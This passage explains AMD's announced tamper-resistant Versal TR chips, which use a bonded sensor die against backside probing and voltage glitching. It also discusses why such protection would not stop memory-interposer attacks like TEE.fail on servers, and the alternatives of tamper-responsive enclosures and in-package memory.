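A chip can also try to detect a physical attack and react. In November 2026 AMD announced the Versal TR series, described in TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. AMD bonds a second die full of sensors to the back of the main one. Manufacturers mount most high-performance chips face down, which leaves the back exposed. Near-infrared light passes through silicon. An attacker who takes off the lid and grinds down the back of the chip can therefore observe the transistors as they switch, or disturb them with a laser. If somebody damages or removes the second die, the chip does not start. AMD also improved the sensors that detect voltage glitching, the technique that broke its firmware TPM.

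These are configurable chips for defence systems, finance, industry and data-centre networks, and AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027. AMD cautions in a footnote that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified attack methods. Nobody outside AMD can test the claim until samples exist. The announcement does not change AMD's position on its EPYC server processors. That September, AMD had declined to release any mitigation for a physical attack on DDR5 servers.

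The protective die would not have stopped TEE.fail even on a server processor, because it guards only the chip. The interposer sits on the wiring between the chip and its memory, and the researchers never opened the processor's package. Protecting that wiring would require sensors over the whole board or the server's case, and the machine would have to erase its keys when the sensors detected tampering. In 2026, AMD recommended tamper-responsive enclosures of this kind to high-risk customers of some older configurable chips. A cloud company using them would still need to be able to replace faulty memory modules.

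Another option is to put the memory in the processor's own package, as NVIDIA does on the H100, which leaves no slot for an interposer. The H100's in-package memory made no difference in the NVIDIA test, because the customer's data never had to reach a protected GPU.
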